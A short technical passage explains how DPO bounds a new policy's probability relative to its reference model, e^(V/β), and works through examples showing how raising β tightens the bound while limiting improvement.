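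For language models, developers can limit the problem by keeping the new policy close to the model that produced the data (the reference model). In their analysis of DPO, Jia and colleagues assume that the new policy's probability for any response is at most e^(V/β) times the reference model's, where V is the largest possible score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With V = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 22,000. Doubling β lowers it to about 150 but leaves the policy less room to improve on the reference model.
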